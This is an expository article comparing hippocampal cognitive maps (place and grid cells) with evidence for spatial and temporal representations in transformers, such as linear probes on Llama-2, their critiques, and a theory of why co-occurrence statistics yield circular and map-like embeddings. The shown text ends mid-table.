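# World representations in transformers and cognitive maps in the hippocampus

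## Cognitive maps in the brain, transformers, and how the two can be compared

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or items relate to one another. It lets a person or animal make inferences about routes or pairs they have not experienced. The idea began with experiments on rats in mazes. Neuroscientists later linked it to the hippocampal formation, which consists of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex next to it. People and animals need these brain regions to form new memories of events and to find their way.

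In recent years the idea has come up again in research on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. Researchers have read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal numbers of language models, and have looked for representations of boards and street maps inside transformers trained on game moves or taxi routes. One modified transformer is mathematically close to a leading model of the hippocampus. Researchers disagree about what these similarities mean. Brains and transformers may have arrived at the same kind of computation, but the similarities could have other explanations. Both learn from the same world, the result can depend on how researchers measure similarity, and some researchers designed their networks to resemble the brain.

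### Tolman's shortcuts

Many psychologists of the 1930s and 1940s explained maze learning as habit. On this view, reward strengthens the link between what a rat senses at a junction and the turn it makes there, and a learned route is a chain of such links. Edward Tolman collected behaviour that habits could not explain. *What is a cognitive map?* (2018), by Behrens, Muller and colleagues, recounts that rats that had explored a maze without reward later took shortcuts to food, and that rats found new routes when experimenters blocked the old ones. In the best-known case, published by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish in 1946, rats learned a roundabout path to a goal box. The experimenters then closed that path and opened a fan of new ones, and many rats chose a path that ran towards the goal, although no reward had ever strengthened that choice. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman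 argued that such rats had learned a map of the maze. He meant the idea to cover all kinds of knowledge, not just space.

The history of cognitive maps is messier than the usual account. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, discusses follow-ups to the fan-shaped maze experiment that, as far as Kim knows, no psychology textbook has mentioned. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's 1948 article as his break with behaviourism badly distorts it. The experiments are also hard to interpret, because a lamp or a smell near the goal can draw a rat in the right direction without a map. A single shortcut is therefore weak evidence of a map until the experimenter has ruled out such cues.

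### Place cells, grid cells and remapping

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded 76 units (roughly, single neurons) in and around the hippocampus of 23 rats on a platform of 24 by 36 cm. Eight of the units fired only, or most, when the rat was in one part of the platform and faced one way. The clearest of the eight also needed a hand pressing on the rat's back to fire, and it stopped responding when the experimenters turned off the lights. They mostly failed to find a single cue that explained the preferred positions. From these eight cells, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a spatial reference map. They also proposed that a signal of intended movement would activate the cells for the positions that come next, so that the map would predict what the rat is about to sense.

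It was a lot to hang on eight cells, but the core of it held up. Neuroscientists now call a hippocampal neuron that fires when the animal is in one part of an environment a place cell. (Other hippocampal neurons, time cells, fire at a particular moment after the start of an interval.)

Grid cells were discovered three decades later. In *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, while rats ran around a circular enclosure two metres wide. Each of these neurons fired at many locations, which formed a lattice of equilateral triangles across the whole floor. The lattice spacing ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but varied by only about 3 cm within one cell's lattice. The lattices of neighbouring cells had the same spacing and orientation but were shifted relative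 to one another, so a handful of cells together covered the floor.

Nothing in a bare enclosure repeats every half metre, so the pattern must come from somewhere else. When the experimenters turned a card on the wall by 90 degrees, all 24 grids that they were recording turned with it. When they put the rats in total darkness, the lattice kept its spacing, although its points blurred or moved a little. In an unfamiliar room the lattice seemed to be there from the start: a cell's firing in the first two minutes already correlated at 0.53 with its firing at the end of the session. Hafting and colleagues concluded that the probable source is path integration, the updating of a position estimate by adding up one's own movements. If the rat starts at $x_0$ and makes the small displacements $v_1, \dots, v_t$, its estimated position is

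$$x_t = x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i .$$

Summing an animal's movements to track its position requires no landmarks, which fits the finding that grid cells keep their firing pattern in the dark. But each step adds a small error, and the sum needs a starting point and a reference direction. Landmarks can supply both, which fits the finding that rotating the cue card rotates the firing pattern.

Place cells and grid cells respond differently when an animal changes rooms. When a rat enters a second box with walls of another colour, its place cells remap. A different set of cells fires, in different spots, and two cells with adjacent firing fields in the first box will probably not have adjacent fields in the second. The grid c
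ell lattice may shift or rotate as a whole, but two grid cells of the same spacing that had adjacent fields in the first box still have them in the second. Lee, Keinath and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying representational structure in CA1 to benchmark theoretical models of cognitive mapping*, found that place cell remapping also has structure, which recurs reliably from brain to brain in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Models based on the distance and direction of nearby boundaries predicted this structure.

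Many models of the hippocampal formation, among them the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, explain the contrast by a division of labour. The medial part of the entorhinal cortex carries structure, meaning the layout common to all flat spaces. The lateral part carries sensory content, such as objects. The hippocampus binds the two, and some of its cells fire for one particular object in one particular location and for neither alone. Behrens and colleagues express the separation before the hippocampus as a factorised probability distribution over neural activity $r$:

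$$P(r_{\text{sensory}}, r_{\text{structure}}) = P(r_{\text{sensory}})\,P(r_{\text{structure}}).$$

Keeping the two factors apart reduces how much an animal has to learn. It can learn how flat space works once, and then store only where things are in each new room. Remapping is the clearest evidence for this scheme, but the regularities that Lee and colleagues found indicate that the separation is not sharp, since some structure common to several environments also reaches the hippocampus.

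### How a transformer works

Engineers developed the transformer for language, without the brain in mind. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network looks up a vector of numbers for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and then a small network processes each token's vector separately. The resulting vector is the token's activation at that layer. The transformer uses the last token's activation at the final layer to compute a probability for each token that might come next.

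Attention works like a soft lookup. The network multiplies every activation by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens by taking dot products, so that a large product means a close match. It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, and turns them into positive weights that sum to one, a step known as softmax. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With all queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the operation that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 is

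$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Suppose a query has scores of 3, 1 and 0 against three keys, after the division. Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the output is mostly the first value. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, give the example of "the cat sat ? the mat". The query at the gap may match the keys of nouns and verbs, and the values of "cat", "sat" and "mat" then point to "on". A language model that writes from left to right also has a mask that limits each token to attending to itself and the tokens before it.

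The formula gives the same average whatever the order of the key-value pairs, so the network needs a position encoding, a signal for where an item lies in the sequence. The usual encoding is a pattern of sines and cosines, unique to each step, which the network adds to the token's vector. Position can also mean a place in some learned structure, and this sense of position links the encoding to path integration.

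The network is trained to predict the next token in a text. It assigns a probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce the penalty, $-\log p$. This repeats across an enormous amount of text. Training doesn't explicitly provide a map or a calendar, so if the network's activations contain something like one, either it helped with prediction or it came along with word statistics that did.

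### Probes, interventions and similarity

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a world representation in a transformer. Researchers collect the activation $h$ for each of many items, such as cities, and fit a linear model $\hat{y} = Wh + b$ that predicts a property $y$, such as latitude. They then test the model on cities they left out of the fit, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a linear model can fit almost any labels on a few hundred items. Even a good score on new cities has more than one possible explanation, since a probe that has picked up only which country a city is in will predict latitude fairly well.

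Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025), in *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, collected accounts of the Cinderella story and of daily routines from 1,100 people, and used a language model to turn each utterance into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Linear classifiers trained on these vectors identified which event an utterance described with more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The vectors therefore contain this information in an easily decodable form, but the result doesn't show whether the language model itself uses it. Shea (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls "decodable" a thin sense of "representation", and the complaint applies to recordings from neurons as much as to a model's activations.

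Interventions address that gap. The researcher edits the activations, say by pushing a city's vector along the direction that a probe found for latitude, and checks whether the network's output changes as if the city were further north. If it does, the direction has a causal role. Lesions and temporary inactivation are cruder versions of this test in animals. A failed edit is hard to interpret because the network may hold the same information in a second place. A successful edit may have pushed the activations into a state that never occurs when the network runs normally. It also matters whether the output that changes comes from the network itself or from a separate classifier. Nour and colleagues shifted their utterance vectors along a line from "start" words to "end" words, and classifiers they had trained to detect early and late events responded accordingly. This shows that the two kinds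 of narrative share a direction for time, but not that the language model relies on that direction when it writes.

Comparing a brain with a network is even harder, because no neuron corresponds to any particular unit. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the distances between items in each system. For $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 50 items make 1,225 pairs. The researcher computes the distance between the two items of each pair in the brain recordings, does the same for the network's activations, and correlates the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that items close together in one system tend to be close together in the other.

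A correlation between the similarities measured in a brain region and in a language model doesn't show why they match. If both systems merely separate living things from tools, that split alone can produce a respectable correlation, even if they don't agree on finer distinctions. The result also depends on the space in which similarity is measured. In the raw vectors of Nour and colleagues, "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" have a similarity of about 0.75 (the maximum is 1), though they belong to different points in the story. "Cinderella wears a ballgown" and "A carriage made of food" have a similarity of only about 0.25, though they belong to adjacent events. Distances followed the plot much better after classifiers converted the vectors into event probabilities. A brain region that tracked the plot could therefore look unlike the language model in the first space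 and like it in the second.

### Four tests for a cognitive map

Matching structures are easy to find, and philosophers have long seen this as a problem. For any five neurons and any five towns, some relation among the neurons will mirror the roads between the towns, if one is free to define that relation however one likes. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, raises this objection to theories on which a mirrored structure alone determines what a representation is about. Shea proposes that the system must use the correspondence, which therefore has to be of a kind the system can use. Shea later describes a structural representation as one where a relation among the internal states stands for a relation among the things they represent. Not everyone thinks this is a special kind of representation. Artiga (2026) uses the name "structuralism" for the view that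 it is, and doubts that the concept can do what its defenders want.

Behrens and colleagues start from behaviour. They argue that, to support flexible action, a map must encode where one is among a task's possible states, encode how those states relate, and transfer to tasks with the same structure but different sensory events. Together, the two lines of work give four tests.

1. Layout: the distances or connections among the internal states preserve those of the domain.
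2. Use: the system relies on that correspondence, so that disturbing it changes behaviour in the way the map predicts.
3. Inference: the system gets relations right that it has never experienced.
4. Reuse: the same structure serves new contents, as the grid lattice does in a new room.

Probes and similarity analysis show how a representation is laid out, but only interventions directly test whether the system uses it. Testing inference and reuse requires cases that the system could not have memorised. An example from Whittington and colleagues covers both. An agent sees a cat, goes north and sees a dog, goes east and sees a frog, goes south and sees a pig, then goes west. To predict that it will see the cat again, the agent has to know that the four moves cancel out, because it has no memory of going west from the pig. Once it knows this, it can make the same kind of prediction in a world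 with different animals.

The hippocampal formation does well on these tests, though the evidence comes from many separate experiments. Grid cells provide the best evidence for layout and reuse. The evidence for inference comes from transitive inference tasks, in which animals that have learned to choose A over B and B over C choose A over C the first time they see that pair. This choice alone doesn't show that they know the order, because A was always rewarded and C never was. Five-item lists are a better test because B and D were each rewarded in one pairing and unrewarded in another, so a preference for B over D is harder to explain without knowledge of the order. Behrens and colleagues accept that simpler associations could solve such tasks in principle, but judge that the evidence on transitive inference strongly favours knowledge of the order. Evidence on use comes from manipulating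 the hippocampus, the entorhinal cortex or the ventral prefrontal cortex, which leaves the trained preferences intact but abolishes the preference for A over C.

The evidence on navigation is weakest about how the brain uses place cells. Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, describes three ways in which place cells could guide a rat to food. The rat's brain might search a list of known links between pairs of places and chain them together. It might replay parts of past routes and join them where they meet. Or activity might spread from the cell for the starting place through the entire array of place cells until it reaches the cell for the goal. All three would get the rat to the food, and much of the recorded activity fits more than one. Shea agrees that the list would not be a structural representation, that the replayed routes would be one but not a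 map, and that only the third should be called a "cognitive map". Shea also grants that we don't yet know whether the replay of place-cell sequences drives navigation. Since it is still unclear how the brain uses even the standard example of a cognitive map, a probe result can hardly settle how a language model uses its representations.

### Coordinates or a graph

"Map" can mean a set of coordinates or a graph. Coordinates give every item a position, so subtracting positions gives the distance and direction between any two items, even if no known route connects them. A graph records only which items are linked. Known links can be combined into new routes, including detours when one link fails, but a graph has no information about straight lines across unexplored ground. A graph would have been enough for Tolman's blocked-route rats, but the rats in the fan-shaped maze needed something closer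 to coordinates, if they really had no cue at the goal.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the hippocampus holds a map of distances or a map of connections. *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template* (Dabaghian et al., 2014) compares it to a subway map, which keeps the order of the stations but drops the distances. In its recordings from rats on a U-shaped track whose arms could be straight or folded, place cells kept their sequence along the track whatever its shape. Other recordings are evidence against a map of connections. When experimenters locked and unlocked doors between four identical boxes, rats learned which ways were open, but their place cells did not respond to the change. However, there is also evidence that people often navigate by something like a graph.

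The two kinds are also closer in mathematics than the contrast suggests. Write the links of a graph as a matrix $T$, whose entries give the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step of a random walk. Then $T^2$ gives the probabilities for two steps, $T^3$ for three, and so on. A discounted sum of these powers,

$$M = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{n} T^{n}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

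is the successor representation: for each state, how often the walker can expect to be in every other state, with distant visits counting for less. Shea names it as a rival explanation for behaviour that others credit to cognitive maps. $T$ and all its powers have the same eigenvectors, the patterns over states that multiplication by $T$ merely rescales, and Behrens and colleagues point out that distances between any two states are easy to compute from them, with no need to simulate the steps in between. For a two-dimensional space the eigenvectors are periodic and resemble the firing of grid cells. A system that has learned nothing except which states follow which can therefore end up with something that works much like coordinates, provided that the links come from a space that has them.

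## Place coordinates and dates read from Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known search for a map inside a language model. It mainly studied Llama-2, a family of language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that Meta released in 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark fed the models the names of places, people, artworks and news stories, and tested whether a linear probe could recover from the activations where each place is or when each event happened. The probe recovered the locations of places across the world to a good approximation. Researchers still dispute whether this makes the activations a map, and much of the evidence dates from 2026.

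### Six datasets and a linear probe

Three of the six datasets contain places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. They include cities, lakes, colleges, bridges and other sites, and the world dataset is limited to places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The other three contain historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name or headline through the model and saved the activation of its last token at every layer. Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so the last token is the first whose activation can depend on the whole name or headline.

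They then fitted the probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 .$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation for one name, and the matching row of $Y$ holds that name's coordinates or date. The second term penalises large weights, which limits overfitting to the training names. The score on new names is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

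| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

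The nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, hardly improved on the linear one, so a weighted sum of the activations can recover nearly all the information about place and date that the nonlinear probe found. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Pythia models did much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because those models were trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama-2.

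Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference to the scores. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered them more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected, and writing the name in capitals also lowered them. The location information therefore depends on the surrounding text more than the phrase "a map of the world" suggests.

### Coordinates or country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most serious objection to their own result. Suppose the activations contain no coordinates, only a separate direction $u_c$ for each country $c$, so that the activation for any French town has a component along the direction for France. If these directions have length one and are at right angles to one another, the probe can set its latitude weights to

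$$w = \sum_c \bar{y}_c \, u_c ,$$

where $\bar{y}_c$ is the average latitude of country $c$. Multiplying $w$ by the activation for a French town then returns France's average latitude, about 46 degrees north. Longitude works the same way. The output would look like a map with every place at the centre of its country, but the geography would be in the probe, which took it from the coordinates in its training data.

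To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured proximity error, which is the share of all predicted positions that lie closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. Random predictions score 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 when the country was in the training data to 0.164 when it was left out. A probe that only added up country labels would have no weight for a missing country and should do little better than chance, so the simplest version of the objection fails.

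When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the probe put it in roughly the right direction from the centre of the data but got its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They also accept that a hierarchy of labels could produce the same result. For example, if the activations mark a country as Spanish-speaking or West African, the probe can place it near others with the same label. Leaving out a century affected dates much less, raising the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. But a missing century is easier to fill in than a missing country because it usually has known centuries on both sides.

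The US dataset avoids the worry about countries but raises the same worry about states. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used the same US places and Llama-2-7B, but did not fix latitude and longitude as the targets. Its method searches for the smooth functions of location that a linear probe can predict best, and it found one that was easier to predict than either coordinate. Modell then rotated the top 32 functions to make each as close to zero as possible over most of the country, and many of them picked out single states. This shows that a linear probe can read off which state a place is in, but doesn't prove that the model stores states as separate features, because the rotation favours localised patterns.

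### What word vectors can already do

Researchers had recovered geography from text long before Llama-2. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan reported recovering the relative locations of cities from patterns of word use, and Louwerse and Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2021 Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found that three early transformers predicted the coordinates of cities no better than Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur near it, and do not process context. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the weak results of such work to small models and short lists of cities, but did not run static embeddings on their own data.

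In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted the same kind of probe to static word embeddings, using the original world places and historical figures and representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. Three sets of embeddings reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, so much of the original result can be obtained without a transformer. Llama-2-7B still did considerably better in Barenholtz's reruns, at 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. That advantage comes from the processing in its layers, because averaging the model's own input vectors over the tokens of a name scored only about as well as the static embeddings.

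Some of the advantage could come from working out which place a name refers to. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name can't distinguish two towns called London. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. The table gives the results for places that have such a vector.

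| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. They do on $R^2$, which squares the errors and so gives a few very large ones a lot of weight. But Pythia's median error is about half that of the article vectors, and Llama-2's is less than a third. For year of death, the article vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.80, close to Llama-2's 0.82, with median errors of 109 and 84 years respectively.

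Barenholtz then examined where the transformers' extra accuracy comes from. Predicting each place's coordinates as the average for its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, higher than the Llama-2 probe's 0.88. Replacing each of the probe's predictions with its average prediction for that country raised its score to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation put historical figures in a meaningful order.

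Llama-2's activations hold some geographic order within countries, not just country labels. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything that a place's country predicts, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53, well above those of the original probe. This is probably because differences between countries dominate the squared error, so the original probe mainly fitted those differences and missed finer detail. Subtracting what the static embeddings share with the remainder lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so static embeddings account for only part of the order within countries. Labels for states and regions could account for more of it.

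When Barenholtz left one whole continent at a time out of the probe's training data, every representation scored below zero, which is worse than giving every missing place the average coordinates of the missing places. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median longitude error was 152 degrees when the Americas were left out. This is a harsh test, since the probe treats longitude as a straight line and has to extrapolate to values far from those in its training data. Still, a probe that had found a general conversion from the model's coordinates to latitude and longitude should have done better.

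These controls undermine the inference from accurate decoding on new names to a model of the world. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack such a model. The article vectors have two advantages over the transformers. Each vector is already tied to a specific place, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place from its name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed word associations can support this much decoding. The analysis does not cover the 70-billion-parameter model or the US and New York datasets, and it does not bear on experiments that edit the activations.

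*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) covers the two missing datasets with an even cruder baseline, predictors trained only on counts of the two- to four-letter fragments in each name. They reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.33 for New York City. For the world and the US, the Llama-2 probes close 63 to 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect one. For New York, they show nothing beyond spelling, because the largest model's score (0.36) is within the baseline's margin of error and the smallest model's (0.22) is below it. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number. Garg's baseline removes most of the support for Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that bigger models could form detailed maps of single cities, which they based on the largest model's relative success on New York.

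### Editing the activations

These results don't show whether the model uses the information when it generates text. As a first step toward finding out, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons (units in the small networks inside each layer) whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found some whose activity tracks a place's location and others whose activity tracks a date, across several kinds of name.

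Gurnee and Tegmark then set two of the space neurons to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia text. Zeroing the first worsened the model's predictions most at codes for types of climate, and zeroing the second worsened them most at words such as "Europe" in phrases about the tallest volcano or highest mountain in Europe. The neurons therefore affect the output, but these effects look more like those of a climate feature and a Europe feature than those of a coordinate. They didn't try to move a city by raising or lowering a space neuron.

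Gurnee and Tegmark did intervene on a time neuron. They gave the model the name of a song, film or book followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade, and fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values. The predicted decade changed in all three examples.

Modell tested dates on a larger scale, with 1,400 works. Modell computed the probe's vector for each year from 1950 to 2020 and added a multiple of it to the activation at the end of the title. This made the model more likely to complete a sentence about the release date with a year close to the target. The edits worked best at layer 8 or 14 of 32, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from about layer 20 on. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. This is good evidence that the model uses the date information, because the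 output moved towards a year chosen in advance. Modell ran no such test for places.

The most direct test for places used smaller models. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes for latitude and longitude on DeBERTa and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They then adjusted a city's activation step by step to move the probe's output towards or away from the city's true coordinates. In one experiment, a separate classifier named the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving the activations towards the true coordinates improved its accuracy, moving them away reduced it, and random changes had no effect. Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, but not by enough to change the answer. The answers also came from the added classifier, not from GPT-Neo itself.

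In another experiment, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence about which country a city is in. Editing its activations for eighty steps towards the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018, while eighty steps away from them lowered it by about 0.5, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates had little to add. Damage to the activations is at least as good an explanation, because pushing an activation far enough in almost any direction can ruin a prediction, and they report no random edits for this experiment that would rule this out. A more informative result would have been GPT-Neo naming Argentina after an edit that moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires.

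### Newer models

Llama-2 is now an old model. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) studied commercial embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector and give outsiders no access to their layers. They built a north-south axis from two pairs of places at opposite extremes, subtracting one vector from the other in each pair and adding the differences, instead of fitting a regression. They then ranked well-known places by how closely their vectors point along that axis. With a Google model, latitude scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80, and longitude scores correlated with true longitude at 0.94.

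Four places can't supply an average coordinate for every country, so the order along these axes must come from the embeddings. This answers the objection that the probe contributes the geography, but not Barenholtz's objection, because neighbouring countries share vocabulary and static embeddings might well produce a similar order. Feuerstein and colleagues compared the axes only with the true coordinates, not with static embeddings. They also built time axes for news articles from 2020 to 2025. These axes put days between the chosen end points in order but did not extend reliably to earlier or later days. Feuerstein and colleagues take this to mean that the axes follow changing news topics and not time in general.

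In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three recent open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, at the scale of a single city. They gave the models a location in Los Angeles or London, asked them to describe the surroundings, and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before further training, the models' answers did about as badly as descriptions picked at random from the training set. This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because a random listing description already has the right style. However, clusters of the models' activations were also scattered almost randomly over the city, so the coordinates alone evoked little local geography.

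Chu and colleagues then trained the models on some districts and tested them on others. With coordinates written as text, the models scored 0.53 to 0.56 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.52 to 0.53. Replacing the text with a continuous encoding of the location, in which nearby points have similar vectors, usually raised the models' scores a little further. The models had learned something about the city beyond what the nearest examples provided, but the margin was small, and the training was designed to teach them this.

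### How the case does on the four tests

Llama-2 passes the layout test at the scale of continents and countries, but the order within them is weaker. Static embeddings have a less precise version of the same layout, so this result doesn't distinguish transformers from them. The evidence that models use these representations is fairly good for dates, because of Modell's steering experiment, but weak for places. Space neurons affect some predictions, but no edit has yet made one of these models treat a city as if it were somewhere else.

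The experiments with missing countries test the probe rather than the model's ability to infer locations, because Llama-2 was trained on text about France whether or not the probe's training data included French towns. A test of the model's inference would describe a place absent from its training text only by its relations to known places, then ask a question whose answer depends on combining those relations. The closest test is that of Chu and colleagues, who withheld districts, and only the specially trained models passed it, narrowly.

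These experiments don't test whether Llama-2 reuses its spatial directions for new places, as grid cells reuse their lattice in a new room. An equivalent test would introduce a fictional country in the prompt and check whether the model represents its towns along the same directions that encode latitude and longitude for real ones. The comparison with the brain is also loose because place cells and path integration track the animal's own position, whereas Llama-2's space neurons respond to place names in text, and the experiments involve no movement.

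## Why word statistics produce circles, timelines and maps

Barenholtz found that static word embeddings hold a rough map of the world, although they are trained only on which words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months, years or places appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are. From this regularity, Karkada and colleagues derive shapes that researchers keep finding in language models, such as a circle for the months and a curved line for the years.

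### From word counts to waves

The theory applies strictly to static embeddings, where the mathematics is manageable. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together (within 16 words, in the experiments), and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. If two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_i P_j$. The matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

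measures the departure from that. Unrelated words have an entry of 0, and words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts have an entry of 0.67.

Karkada and others showed earlier that Word2Vec-style training approximately compresses this matrix. An embedding with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues, and each word's coordinates are its entries in those eigenvectors, multiplied by the square roots of the corresponding eigenvalues. With enough dimensions, the geometry of the twelve month vectors depends only on the 12-by-12 block of $M$ for the months. Their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, are then the eigenvectors of that block (after subtracting the average vector).

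Now suppose that each entry in the block depends only on the time between the two months, so that $M_{ij} = C(x_i - x_j)$ for some function $C$, known as the kernel. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, and each row of the block is the row above it shifted by one month. Multiplying such a matrix by a wave gives

$$\sum_j C(x_i - x_j)\cos(k x_j) = \Big[\sum_a C(a)\cos(ka)\Big]\cos(k x_i),$$

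where $a$ runs over the possible intervals. The same wave comes out, multiplied by the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue. The same holds for sines. The embeddings therefore consist of waves over the calendar, and the kernel determines only how large each wave is.

Text comes fairly close to this ideal. In 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the entries for pairs of months fall off roughly exponentially with the interval between them, except for each month's entry with itself. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports that, in a smaller sample of 17 million words, the average for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among month pairs. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that there are no negative eigenvalues, but the full Wikipedia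 matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. As a result, the theory usually gets the absolute size of the waves wrong, though it predicts their relative sizes well.

### The months worked through

Place the twelve months evenly on a loop of length 2, so that neighbours are 1/6 apart and January is 1 away from July. Let co-occurrence fall off as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$ with $\sigma = 1$. Since "January" in a text about April may mean last January or next January, the kernel adds up the contributions from all years:

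$$C(\Delta x) = \sum_{n} e^{-|\Delta x + 2n|/\sigma}.$$

Only waves that complete a whole number of cycles fit on the loop, which means $k = \pi, 2\pi, 3\pi$ and so on. If the loop had very many points, the squared amplitude of each wave would be $2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$. For exactly twelve months, and with $q = e^{-1/6}$, the wave with $n$ cycles a year has a squared amplitude of

$$a_n^2 = \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{1-q^2}{1 - 2q\cos(30^\circ n) + q^2}.$$

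| Wave | Cycles per year | Many points | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = \pi$ | 1 | 0.184 | 0.189 |
| $k = 2\pi$ | 2 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| $k = 3\pi$ | 3 | 0.022 | 0.028 |

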